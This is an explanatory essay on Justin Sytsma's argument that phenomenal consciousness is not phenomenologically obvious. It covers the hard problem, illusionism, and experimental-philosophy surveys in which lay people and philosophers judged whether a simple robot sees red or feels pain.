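# Justin Sytsma's "Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness"

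## The claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious

*Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness* is a short paper by Justin Sytsma, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2009. It concerns phenomenal consciousness, a feature that seeing red, feeling pain and many other mental states supposedly share, in that there is something it is like to be in them. Many philosophers and a growing number of brain scientists think its existence is too obvious to need an argument, since anyone who has tasted or felt anything already knows about it. Sytsma denies that it is obvious. He also believes that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, though he left the full defence of that view to his doctoral dissertation, *Phenomenal Consciousness as Scientific Phenomenon?* (2010).

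Sytsma wrote the paper as a doctoral student in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh, and later joined the philosophy staff at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Much of his work is in experimental philosophy, which applies scientific methods to philosophical questions. The university's *Philosophy staff research interests* lists conceptions of pain and consciousness among its experimental philosophers' topics. The 2009 paper relies on one such study, which tested whether people would say that a simple robot sees red or feels pain.

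### Phenomenal consciousness and qualia

Writers usually introduce phenomenal consciousness with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What is it like to be a bat?* Nagel wrote that for an organism to have conscious experience at all means, basically, that "there is something it is like to ...". The phrase is hard to paraphrase, and most writers explain it with examples. There may well be something it is like to be a bat or a cat, but hardly anyone thinks there is something it is like to be a rock.

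Philosophers apply the same test to single mental states. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (2018) sorts these states in a way that most philosophers accept. Seeing a bright red square and feeling pain both pass the test, but the belief that Paris is in France fails when the person who holds it isn't thinking about Paris. The states that pass are usually grouped into perceptual experiences such as hearing a C sharp, bodily sensations such as nausea, and felt emotions such as happiness or depression. Beliefs and desires typically fail the test.

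Writers generally explain the "something" in "something it is like" by pointing to the qualities a person is aware of during the experience, which are called qualia (singular: quale). In *Qualia*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2004) gives as examples the salty taste and crunchy texture of potato chips, and the smell of dogs that have been out in the rain. In a book of the same year, he adds the feeling of hanging by tiny fingerholds on a cliff, a couple of metres above the last secure foothold. He calls such feelings and sensations the building blocks of conscious experience.

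Nobody in this debate disputes that someone looking at a ripe tomato is aware of redness. Calling that redness a quale, in the sense that matters for Sytsma, adds the claim that it is a quality of the person's mental state. One could instead suppose that it is a quality of the tomato.

Some definitions of phenomenal consciousness try to avoid building in qualia. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Eric Schwitzgebel defines it by examples alone. His positive examples include sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams, and his negative ones include the release of growth hormone and standing intentions. He wants a definition that even philosophers wary of dualism, or of the idea that experience is private, can accept. It is easier to call phenomenal consciousness obvious in this thin sense than in the sense that includes qualia, which is the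 one Sytsma attacks.

### The hard problem and the meta-problem

Chalmers (1995) described the really hard problem of consciousness as explaining why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience, or phenomenal consciousness. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining learning, memory, the integration of perceptual information and the ability to report on one's own states. These are easy only by comparison, since solving them might take a century or two of difficult research. But scientists know that a solution would identify a neural or computational mechanism that performs the function in question.

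That recipe seems to fail for experience. Suppose researchers had found the mechanism for every function that goes with seeing a tomato, such as telling it apart from the leaves, reaching for it and saying "red". They would apparently still have to explain why all this activity comes with any experience of redness. Chalmers thinks the hard problem is hard because of this further question.

The meta-problem is the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. It concerns what Chalmers calls problem reports, such as the remark that it is hard to see how consciousness could be physical. Making such a remark is behaviour, so explaining it is, strictly speaking, one of the easy problems. Some philosophers and scientists hope that the explanation will also dispose of the hard problem, by showing that the special properties people attribute to experience are an illusion. Chalmers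 takes that position seriously but rejects it. He suspects that the intuitions behind problem reports are common well beyond academic philosophy, but grants that how common they are is an empirical question. He says he is neutral on whether ordinary people have a single concept covering all phenomenally conscious states, as opposed to separate concepts of pain and of colour experience.

### The new science of consciousness

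Sytsma's paper is about a group of scientists who took up the hard problem from the philosophers. He calls their enterprise the new science of consciousness, a name he takes from the scientists themselves. In 1996 the psychologist Max Velmans wrote of creating such a science by combining the findings of ordinary third-person research with the "first-person" evidence of human experience. A year later the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars compared it to the new science of Galileo and Copernicus. Baars conceded that most announcements of new sciences prove to be false alarms, but he thought this one was genuine because serious brain scientists were exploring conscious experience for the first time in the century since William James's *Principles of Psychology*. Koch made a similar claim in *The Inchoate Science of Consciousness*: "A new scientific field is being born".

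Jeffrey Gray, another psychologist, described how the field had changed in the preface to his 2004 book, subtitled *Creeping up on the Hard Problem*. In 1971 he had published a paper on the question that Chalmers later made famous, and received two requests for reprints. Behaviourism still dominated psychology, positivism still dominated philosophy, and consciousness was almost a forbidden topic. Philosophers commonly answered the question by saying that states of mind were states of the brain, which Gray thought was a cop-out. He believed scientists would eventually have to explain how states of consciousness fit into neuroscience, given that the brain seems to create them. By 2004 he could point to new journals, new associations and many hundreds of articles.

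Sytsma says that this science is ultimately focused on solving the hard problem, but some of its leading figures, including Francis Crick and Christof Koch, set that problem aside in their daily work. Crick and Koch (2003) describe it as the problem of qualia, "the redness of red, the painfulness of pain, and so on", and say that a head-on approach appears fruitless. They look instead for neural correlates of consciousness, which they define as the smallest set of events in neurons that gives rise to one specific aspect of a conscious percept, such as the colour or movement of an object.

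Crick and Koch still hope that a causal account of the neural correlates of consciousness will make the problem of qualia clearer. Koch is blunter in the closing chapter of his 2004 book, a made-up interview that Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science printed. When the interviewer asks whether finding the correlates would solve the mystery, Koch answers "No, no, no!" Researchers would still have to explain why certain complex organisms have subjective experiences, and why those experiences appear the way they do. He compares finding the correlates to discovering the structure of DNA, from which biologists learned where to look for the mechanism of heredity. So Sytsma describes the field's ambition correctly, even though the laboratory work mostly involves monkeys and electrodes.

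Sytsma's evidence about the field is a handful of passages from well-known books and articles, and he admits that he had no space for a fuller survey. The writers are at least prominent. The philosopher John Searle reviewed Koch's book in The New York Review of Books and called it the best book on consciousness by a neuroscientist that he had seen in the past few years.

### One heading for many qualities

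Sytsma points out that these scientists apply one term to many different things. A salty taste, a crunchy texture, the smell of a wet dog and the fear or thrill of a bad position on a cliff seem to have little in common. They reach people through different senses, and the cliff example hardly belongs to any one sense. Koch treats them as instances of a single kind, as Crick and Koch do with the redness of red and the painfulness of pain. Koch goes further in his interview chapter, listing feelings, qualia, awareness and phenomenal experiences together and adding "call it what you want".

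On this way of thinking, the items are all qualia, and a mental state is phenomenally conscious if it has qualia. The concept of phenomenal consciousness also gives these qualities a location. Koch says that qualia are real and arise from certain privileged brain processes. Crick and Koch describe a percept of red as private, meaning that only the owner of the brain has access to it. One person can tell another that two shades look the same, but cannot convey exactly what the red is like.

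The hard problem, as these scientists pose it, depends on where redness is located. They ask how neurons could produce redness, a question that arises only if the brain does produce it. If the redness belonged to the tomato's skin, a neuroscientist would still have to explain how people detect and respond to it, but not how the activity of cells produces it.

### "We all know what consciousness is"

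Sytsma takes his example of the claim he opposes from the opening line of *Ignorance and Imagination*, a 2006 book by the philosopher Daniel Stoljar. Stoljar treats the "phenomenological obviousness" of conscious experience as settled, then names two central facts about experience, that it is philosophically puzzling and that we are scientifically ignorant of it. Something is phenomenologically obvious if it is evident just from having experiences, without any theory. Sytsma also describes the idea as the thought that phenomenal consciousness is manifest in introspection, or that everyone knows it from their own case.

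According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stoljar traces our puzzlement to the mistaken conviction that non-experiential facts do not settle the facts about experience. He was not trying to show that the mind is non-physical. People can evidently agree that phenomenal consciousness is obvious while disagreeing about what it is.

The scientists say similar things, and Sytsma collects their remarks in a footnote. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey writes that each of us knows what consciousness is "in the privacy of our own minds". Crick says that "in a general way we all know what consciousness is like", and Gerald Edelman that "we all know what consciousness is". Gray says that everyone knows it "as an empirical fact" in their personal lives. Koch considers first-person experiences "brute facts of life", and would want extraordinary evidence before concluding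 that qualia and feelings are illusory.

Some of these remarks are stronger than others. Crick and Edelman may just be trying to get past the demand for a definition. Koch, at least, has little patience with that demand. In the interview chapter he says it is too early for formal definitions, and asks how far molecular biologists would have got in the 1950s if they had worried about exactly what they meant by a gene. A reader could accept that everyone roughly knows what "consciousness" refers to and still wonder whether everyone knows about qualia. Gray's and Koch's remarks are harder to read as claims only about what the word refers to, because Gray calls the knowledge empirical, and Koch mentions qualia by name and puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts them.

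Philosophers make a related assumption about the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma discussed it in an article published the same year as his paper and written with Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh who collaborated with him on the early experiments and later co-chaired his dissertation committee. They note that philosophers commonly trace the concept to a pretheoretical one, which Ned Block has called "the common-sense conception of subjective experience". They complained that nobody had adequately tested this assumption, despite its influence on the debate.

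### What follows if the claim is true

Calling phenomenal consciousness phenomenologically obvious treats its existence as evident to anyone, like the existence of rainbows. Scientists who study it can then start by asking how the brain produces it, without first showing that it exists. A scientist who proposes a new particle, by contrast, has to give her colleagues some reason to believe in it.

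Stoljar's opening line contains an argument for this kind of research. If conscious experience plainly exists and science knows nothing about it, then scientists should study it. Sytsma thinks this conclusion is reasonable given the two supposed facts, and says that the new scientists drew it. He adds that if phenomenal consciousness is real, it poses a significant problem, and nobody should blame these scientists for taking it seriously.

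But perhaps nobody has explained phenomenal consciousness because there is no such phenomenon. An early version of the paper, *Is phenomenal consciousness a problem for the brain sciences?*, starts from the oddity that science still does not understand such a supposedly evident part of the world after twenty years of work aimed at it. Anyone who accepts that phenomenal consciousness is obvious will immediately dismiss the suggestion that it does not exist, much as they would if told there are no rainbows. Sytsma therefore has to address obviousness before that suggestion will be considered. This is why he presents the paper as a first step and leaves aside other possible arguments for the reality of phenomenal consciousness.

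### From conference talk to journal article

The early version was a contributed paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 21st biennial meeting, held in Pittsburgh in 2008. Sytsma posted it to the PhilSci Archive, an online repository for philosophy of science, on 4 November 2008, and posted a version under the present title on 29 January 2009. The article was then published in *Philosophy of Science*, volume 76, issue 5, pages 958 to 969, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications. The journal's website gives an online date of 1 January 2022, which can mislead readers looking for the year of publication. Sytsma's acknowledgements thank Machery, the philosopher of science Ken Schaffner and the audience at the 2008 meeting.

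In the 2008 abstract, Sytsma called the non-existence of phenomenal consciousness "one possibility". In the abstract of the journal version, he asserted that it does not exist, although the task he set himself had not changed. The 2008 abstract is more explicit about what he disputes. There he distinguished the qualities people are aware of in experience from the classification of those qualities as mental, and denied only that this classification is obvious.

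## Sytsma's argument and the dissertation's wider denial

Sytsma does not number the steps of his argument in *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, but it comes down to four premises:

1. If its obviousness is to justify belief in phenomenal consciousness by itself, phenomenal consciousness must be evident from experience without help from theory.
2. For phenomenal consciousness to be evident in that way, it must be evident from experience that qualities such as a salty taste are qualities of mental states.
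3. If experience made that evident, lay people would have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, at least implicitly, since they have the same experiences as philosophers and scientists.
4. Lay people do not have the concept.

It follows that phenomenal consciousness is not phenomenologically obvious. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 4 rests on survey evidence, mainly a study in which lay people said that a simple robot saw red but denied that it felt pain. The other three premises are philosophical claims.

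### Why Sytsma tests lay people

In Premise 1, Sytsma holds his opponents to their claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious in common experiences. If it is evident in tasting a potato chip, then people in effect observe it, and it would be unreasonable to doubt it. He thinks the appeal to obviousness has so much force because it draws on such experiences and not on what people learn in a philosophy seminar.

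In a footnote, Sytsma accepts that people can reasonably call on theoretical assumptions when they argue that something exists, but they are then giving a different kind of argument. To use my own comparison, a radiologist may find a hairline fracture obvious on an X-ray when the patient can't see it. The radiologist's judgement depends on training, but this doesn't weaken it, because physics and anatomy support it and the patient accepts both. The two sides of the debate about phenomenal consciousness disagree about the theory itself, so defenders of phenomenal consciousness can't rely on it in the same way. Premise 1 seems safe to me without any special assumptions beyond that disagreement.

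The same worry makes experts' reports weak evidence. Many philosophers and scientists find phenomenal consciousness obvious, but they have also studied theories of it, and Sytsma raises the possibility that they are reading those theories into their experience. Lay people taste the same chips without that training, so their views are a better test of what the tasting makes evident. If they lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness, the experts probably got it from something other than tasting the chips.

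### Does premise 2 ask too much?

Nobody doubts that the chip tastes salty, but Sytsma says this is not enough to apply the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The new scientists use that concept to sort mental states into those that have qualia and those that lack them. To apply it to a taste, a person has to take the saltiness to belong to a mental state, and not just to the chip.

Many phenomenal realists (those who believe in phenomenal consciousness) would not recognise this as their view. Chalmers defines phenomenal properties as properties individuated by what it is like to have them, which leaves open where redness is. The philosopher Michael Tye is also a realist, yet Sytsma quotes his observation that common sense takes colours to be properties of surfaces. Such a realist could find it obvious that there is something it is like to taste salt without finding it at all obvious that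 saltiness is mental.

Schwitzgebel has worked out a careful version of this position in a commentary on Keith Frankish, who denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. Frankish had argued that realists must define phenomenal consciousness either so ambitiously, as non-physical or infallibly known, that it probably doesn't exist, or so modestly that they have in effect given it up. Schwitzgebel tries to avoid both outcomes by defining it through examples. He asks readers to press their palms against their closed eyes and notice the swarm of colours, to imagine someone singing "Happy Birthday", and to remember the fear of a near-accident on the road. For contrast he offers the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the intestines, and the disposition to answer "twenty-four" when asked for six times four. He then defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature, in folk-psychological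 terms, that the experiences have and the contrasting examples lack.

He adds that the definition must leave people room to wonder, at least for a moment, about unclear cases such as snails. Otherwise, he leaves out nearly everything that critics find suspicious. His definition doesn't require experiences to be simple, private, ineffable or non-physical, and his best guess is that none of these is true of experiences in general. He also doesn't say whether redness belongs to the mind or to the tomato. Someone who thinks that tomatoes stay red in the dark can still pick out the feature he means, so premise 2 is false of phenomenal consciousness in his sense.

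Sytsma has a partial answer, because he limits his claim to phenomenal consciousness as the new scientists understand it. Koch does assume that the brain produces the saltiness when he asks how a salty taste emerges from networks of neurons. But this defence narrows the result, because a philosopher such as Stoljar, whose opening line is Sytsma's main example of the obviousness claim, could accept the whole argument and reply that he had a less demanding notion of phenomenal consciousness in mind.

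Schwitzgebel's definition works only if a single obvious category fits the examples, and he admits that this is "a fairly strong claim about folk psychology". Evidence that lay people see nothing in common between seeing red and feeling pain would count against that claim. So a realist who avoids premise 2 this way still has to deal with premise 4.

Even so, Schwitzgebel's claim requires less of lay people than Sytsma tests for. They only have to grasp the concept after seeing plenty of examples, as his eight-year-old daughter would if he drew her some rectangles and some triangles. Sytsma's 2009 paper relies on a survey that asked about seeing red or feeling pain without first giving participants examples to learn from. To test Schwitzgebel's claim, one would show people his examples and see how they sorted new cases.

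### Could people overlook something evident?

English speakers release a small puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not after the "p" in "spin". They have heard the difference all their lives, and can feel it with a hand in front of the mouth, but few people without training in phonetics have a concept of it. Phenomenal consciousness might likewise be present in every experience lay people have without their having a concept of it, in which case they would fail Sytsma's test anyway.

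Sytsma allows that the lay concept may be implicit, so people need no word for it as long as they treat the relevant states alike. That doesn't help much with the puff of air, since most English speakers take the two sounds to be the same. Sytsma doesn't discuss such cases, but his best reply is probably that nobody would call the puff of air obvious. The scientists he quotes say that we all know what consciousness is, which hardly fits something most people never notice. But a realist could drop "we all know" and say only that anyone who attends closely to experience can confirm that phenomenal consciousness exists. Premise 3 seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because this would still be a justification without theory and would make the premise false.

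Another difficulty is that people might have a concept of how pain feels and a concept of how red looks without having one that covers both. Chalmers raises this in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* in reply to a later survey by Sytsma and Eyyuphan Ozdemir, but it applies equally to premise 3. A person might find it evident that painfulness is a quality of her own mental state, and that saltiness is too, without ever thinking of grouping the two together.

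Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, replies that separate concepts are an interesting but different topic, because the scholars who call consciousness obvious mean its phenomenal character in general. Philip Goff, for instance, writes that the property is "part of our common-sense picture of the world", and that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster. Wyrwa is right about what these writers claim. A realist who fell back on separate concepts would have to give up the claim that everyone already knows the general phenomenon.

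### Noticing something or learning a theory

Sytsma treats philosophical training as a possible source of contamination, but training can also help people notice things. Music students learn to hear intervals they previously missed, and we don't usually suspect that they are reading music theory into the sound. Sytsma's paper does not consider this possibility.

Schwitzgebel thinks that people can learn the concept of phenomenal consciousness from examples, much as they can learn a colour concept, and this comparison helps the realist. Suppose someone's language has no word for pink. A teacher shows her a pink pen, a pink shirt and some photographs, mentions ham and cherry blossom, and adds some orange and pale blue things for contrast. She has learned the concept, without accepting any theory of colour, once she can sort new objects much as everyone else does and confirm that pink things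 exist.

The trouble with the pen example is that the teacher can hold up a pen but not a phenomenal property. Wyrwa notes that people can make their words for animals more precise by pointing at animals, but cannot do this with their words for the mind. He also thinks that researchers have no established way to draw lay people's attention to phenomenal consciousness without teaching them about it. Wyrwa is discussing survey design, but philosophy teachers face the same problem. When a student comes to agree that experience has phenomenal properties, it is hard to tell whether she has noticed something or adopted her teacher's view.

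Owesen (2021), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, distinguishes acquiring the concept of phenomenal consciousness from acquiring the belief that it applies to anything. Philosophy teachers often use the story of Mary, a scientist and expert on colour who has lived in a black-and-white room and then sees a red tomato. A teacher who calls it intuitively plausible that Mary learns what it is like to see red may pass on the concept and the belief together. A more neutral teacher could explain that philosophers have stipulated a new, technical sense of "what it is like", and that some claim Mary learns something in this sense. Owesen suggests that the students might then pick up only the concept. If they then found it obvious that the concept applied to their own experience, that would be some evidence that they had noticed something.

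Critics have also asked whether lay people's quick answers matter. According to Wyrwa, the philosopher Brian Talbot argued that judgements about consciousness call for slow, reflective thinking. Sytsma and Machery (2012) replied in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, and Wyrwa reports that participants they prompted to reflect still said that the robot saw red. This is a fair answer to Talbot, but a weaker answer to the comparison with music students, who need months of practice and not just a moment's thought.

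### From "not obvious" to "does not exist"

Phenomenal consciousness might exist even if all four premises are true. Viruses, for example, exist even though nobody can tell that just from having a cold. The 2009 paper does not cover other grounds for belief, so a reader could accept all of it and still believe in phenomenal consciousness as the best explanation of something else.

Sytsma addresses that reader in his dissertation. He argues in the abstract that phenomenal consciousness has resisted scientific explanation, while what is in fact phenomenologically obvious has not. He concludes that phenomenal consciousness is an "unneeded and unwarranted theoretical construct" that the scientific evidence does not support. Judging by the earlier papers, what is obvious is the redness of the tomato and the saltiness of the chip, but not whether these qualities are mental.

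Twenty years of failure is weak evidence that there is nothing to explain. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that science can handle what is obvious, which a believer in the hard problem denies. Sytsma could reply that the hard problem seems pressing only to someone who has already classified redness as mental. If he is right, the paper's conclusion also provides much of the support for the dissertation's argument, because the main reason for thinking that science has left something out would be a piece of theory.

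According to the abstract, Sytsma describes how the new scientists understand phenomenal consciousness, connects this to recent philosophy, and assesses their reasons for believing in it. His keywords include "scientific data" and "scientific phenomena". Philosophers of science often use "data" for the measurements scientists collect and "phenomena" for the stable effects they infer from those measurements. On that usage, a participant's report of seeing red is data, and the question in the dissertation's title is whether such data support the existence of phenomenal consciousness.

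In the summary for his 2009 dissertation fellowship, Sytsma already denied that there is such a phenomenon, but did not yet mention that what is obvious has not resisted explanation. He defended the dissertation on 5 August 2010. Machery and Schaffner chaired the committee, which also included Anil Gupta, Peter Machamer and Jesse Prinz. Prinz and Joshua Knobe had published the best-known evidence that lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and Sytsma had disputed that evidence in part of the 2009 paper.

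### Illusionism

Like Sytsma, illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, but they usually grant that it seems to exist and want to explain why. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish considers calling this position eliminativism but finds the word unsatisfactory because it suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is simply a theoretical error, and that illusionists reject that belief as part of a wider rejection of folk psychology.

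"Theoretical error" describes Sytsma's view rather well. He thinks that people who believe in phenomenal consciousness have added a theory to what they experience. He does not need to reject folk psychology, because he thinks the concept of phenomenal consciousness was never part of it.

This difference affects what each side has to explain. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, says that illusionism strikes most people as absurd, and that illusionists should be able to explain why. If lay people have no concept of phenomenal consciousness, Sytsma only has to explain why its non-existence seems absurd to philosophers and some scientists.

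Owesen discusses an explanation that would suit him, educationism, which holds that people come to believe in phenomenal consciousness through exposure to theoretical ideas. He develops a version for philosophy students, who want to be among the people philosophers count as normal and who keep reading that only a philosopher could deny phenomenal consciousness or that the denial is "ludicrous". This is speculative, and Owesen does not claim to know that it is true. But its prediction differs from that of illusionism. If the illusion comes from innate features of the mind, as illusionists tend to think, belief in phenomenal consciousness should be widespread. An illusionist could still say that the illusion arises only when people examine their own experience, which they rarely do and which a question about a robot would not prompt them to do.

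Illusionists have their own reply to the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious. Chalmers has used the claim in what he calls a Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. The argument is that illusionism must be false because it is obvious that we have phenomenal experiences. François Kammerer replies in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that realists cannot adequately support this premise without begging the question. Owesen makes a similar point about realists who say they are directly acquainted with phenomenal consciousness, since an eliminativist who denies that it exists will also deny the acquaintance.

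These replies fill a gap in Sytsma's argument. The argument works against the claim that everybody knows phenomenal consciousness exists, but no survey of lay people will persuade a realist who says "I know it from my own case".

### Dropping the word "consciousness"

Elizabeth Irvine reaches a sceptical conclusion by a different argument. In her doctoral thesis, *Consciousness science*, she identifies methodological problems in the search for measures, models and explanations of consciousness. In a part she published separately, she applies signal detection theory, which separates how well people detect a stimulus from how willing they are to say that they did. Someone who denies having seen a faint flash may have seen nothing or may just be cautious, and if researchers can't tell which, they don't know whether they have measured the person's experience.

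Owesen separates the claim that phenomenal consciousness does not exist from the proposal to stop talking about it in science or philosophy, and cites Irvine as a defender of the proposal. Neither implies the other. Phenomenal consciousness might be real but useless to scientists because they have no good way to measure it. And Sytsma could be right that it doesn't exist, while people still use the word "consciousness" to mean being awake or being able to report what one sees. Irvine's case therefore threatens more of the working science than Sytsma's does.

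Owesen thinks the proposal is hard to motivate because people are free to use words however they like. As a reply to Irvine, this seems too quick. Scientists may be free to keep the word, but if their measures do not pick out one thing, using it will mislead them about what they have found.

### How later sceptics use the argument

Ozdemir, who wrote his doctoral thesis in Wellington under Sytsma and Eugen Fischer, has taken the idea furthest. In *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses* (2022), he argues that philosophers mostly defend the existence of phenomenal consciousness by appealing to intuitions they assume are widespread. He presents evidence that these intuitions are not widespread, and concludes that this defence fails. Chalmers's meta-problem then matters less, because it concerns only a minority of people. Ozdemir proposes a "reverse meta-problem" for realists, who must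 explain why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness when so few people have the intuition.

This is a broader challenge than the one in Sytsma's 2009 paper, but the same reply about training can be made to it. If the minority have learned to notice something, their small number is not evidence that they are wrong.

Owesen draws a more modest conclusion, that nobody yet knows whether common sense supports realists about phenomenal consciousness or those who deny it exists. Realists often dismiss the denial as an offence against common sense, but they need evidence for that. Owesen examines five studies that might provide it and finds that the participants in each could have given the same answers without believing in phenomenal consciousness. Owesen also considers Sytsma's results ambiguous.

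## Testing whether lay people have the concept

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published experiments that seem to contradict premise 4. They could not ask people directly whether they believed in phenomenal consciousness, because everyday English has no word for it. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, calls this the problem of a missing folk term. In a large database of conversations with children, the word "hurt" occurs 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, but Reuter found "conscious" only once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story. Knobe and Prinz instead asked which mental states people would ascribe to a company.

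Knobe and Prinz had participants rate sentences about the invented Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about states such as beliefs and intentions averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while those about states such as excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. In another experiment, participants rated a sentence saying that Acme regrets its recent decision at 6.1, but one saying that it is feeling regret at only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that lay people will attribute regret to a company but not the feeling of regret, and so must have a concept that separates feelings from other states.

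Sytsma and Machery objected in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009) that companies also differ from people in what they can do. Acme can't smile, laugh or wag its tail, so even someone with no concept of phenomenal consciousness might find it odd to call Acme joyful. They asked students to rate sentences that described only companies' behaviour. A sentence about building a new factory scored 6.7, and one about eating a burrito with hot sauce scored 1.2. This gap was comparable to the one they found when they reran Knobe and Prinz's sentences, even though people can know that companies don't eat without having a concept of consciousness.

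Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagined that Microsoft had a department that watched the cash flow and warned the other departments when it fell too low, and that those departments then stopped their projects to reflect on their mistakes. Microsoft would then be in a state with much the same causes and effects as depression. Sytsma and Machery doubted that anyone reading about Acme imagines such a department. They also thought people associate depression with bodily symptoms such as headaches and lost sleep. Their participants rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" 2.0 and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" 1.9.

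The result about regret had a simpler flaw. Only the sentence without "feeling" included a phrase specifying what Acme regretted. When Sytsma and Machery moved that phrase to the other sentence, the "feeling" version scored slightly but not significantly higher. This comparison was also flawed, because "Acme Corporation regrets" is an odd sentence whatever one thinks about companies. Adam Arico later tested every combination, and Reuter reports that the word "feeling" made no difference, while the extra phrase made a substantial difference.

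So Knobe and Prinz had not shown that lay people have the concept, but Sytsma and Machery had not yet ruled this out.

### The robot and the red box

For their own experiment, Sytsma and Machery compared a human called Timmy with Jimmy, a simple robot that doesn't look human. They needed an agent that could do what a person does without seeming too much like one. Acme was too unlike a person, while an android such as Data from *Star Trek* would be too similar, since people might grant it every mental state they grant a human. They reported the results in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which they posted as a preprint in 2009 and published in 2010.

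In the stories about seeing, Jimmy or Timmy has to pick out a red box from among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door, and he succeeds. In the stories about pain, the red box gives him an electric shock and he doesn't try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" (or the same about Timmy) on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 marked "not sure". The researchers gave the same stories to philosophers, who could be expected to know the concept and to deny both states to the robot. If lay people had the concept too, they should answer in the same way. Wyrwa gives the mean answers:

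| | Human sees red | Human feels pain | Robot sees red | Robot feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |

All eight means differ significantly from 4. The two groups agreed about the human, and agreed that the robot felt no pain. They disagreed about whether the robot saw red, with lay people leaning towards yes and philosophers towards no.

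The philosophers also rated the robot differently for the two states. Their mean rating was 1.46 points lower for pain than for red, while the lay people's was 2.61 points lower. Judging by these gaps alone, the two groups differ only in degree. If having the concept meant giving a robot the same score for both states, the philosophers would lack it too.

This is why the inference depends on the scale's midpoint, 4. The philosophers' means are both below 4, as one would expect if they thought the robot had no experiences and were just surer that it felt no pain. The lay people's means fall on opposite sides of 4. Someone who accepts that the robot sees red but denies that it feels pain doesn't seem to be looking for one feature that both states require.

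Still, the philosophers' average rating of 3.48 is only about half a point below "not sure", and their answers varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.94), so some must have answered on the yes side. Wyrwa also complains that researchers in this field analyse such ratings with statistical methods whose assumptions the ratings violate. Those methods treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but participants may not. A count of the people who answered above 4 would have been easier to interpret.

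The difference between the groups seems to be real. This study was one of 40 in experimental philosophy that the XPhi Replicability Project selected to repeat, and according to Wyrwa, lay people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Ozdemir found the same split between red and pain among lay people in 2019. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the answers mean. Several critics object that lay people who say the robot "sees red" mean only that it detects the colour. Sytsma replies to them in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018). Other critics question how participants reached their answers and what they assumed about robots.

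### Were the answers too quick?

Talbot wanted reflective judgements but suspected that lay people had answered using System One, the fast and automatic kind of thinking. System One would produce the same answers whether or not they had phenomenal consciousness. If so, we can't learn from their answers what their experience makes evident to them.

Sytsma and Machery responded with three studies, which Sytsma describes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. They changed the red box to a blue one, which avoids the idiom "seeing red" for being angry. In one study, participants answered the question about Jimmy and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that measure how readily people override their first thoughts. Most said that Jimmy saw blue, and their scores did not correlate with their answers. In another, participants did the puzzles first, to prompt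 the more reflective among them to think carefully, and most of those who solved at least one still said that Jimmy saw blue. Most participants also said this in the remaining study, where the researchers handed out the story on a very poor printout because psychologists had found that people reason more carefully when a problem is hard to read.

Sytsma admits that these studies can't show that the original participants were reflecting, because quick and careful thinking may lead to the same answer. Talbot maintained the objection in a reply in the same journal, *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the "hard problem" of consciousness* (2012).

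Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols made almost the opposite criticism. They think cues such as a face or interactive behaviour lead people to classify something as an agent, which inclines them to ascribe many kinds of mental states to it, including pain. In their view, participants in the robot study had time to reflect and overrode this inclination. If they are right, people do initially treat seeing red and feeling pain alike. But this would not show that people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, because they are also inclined to ascribe beliefs and other states that there is nothing it is like to be in.

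### Valence and function

Sytsma and Machery proposed that lay people sort mental states by valence, which is whether a state feels good or bad, rather than by whether there is something it is like to be in them. Pain is unpleasant, but seeing red is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Their participants also denied that the robot Jimmy felt anger. Reuter reports that participants in an experiment on smell were more willing to credit a robot with "odorless smells" than with the smell of vomit or bananas.

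Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan tested this proposal in two experiments on smells and felt emotions. They found that what people ascribed to a simple robot depended on their assumptions about its function, not on valence. They concluded that the earlier answers reflected what lay people think about robots rather than about experience.

Sytsma abandoned the valence account in 2012 after further experiments, and now favours the naive view, on which lay people take colours to be qualities of objects and pains to be qualities of body parts. This change does little to weaken his case against obviousness. In the *Robots of the Dawn* chapter, he distinguishes the negative claim that lay people don't classify mental states as philosophers do from any positive account of how they classify them. The negative claim could be true even if nobody finds the right positive account.

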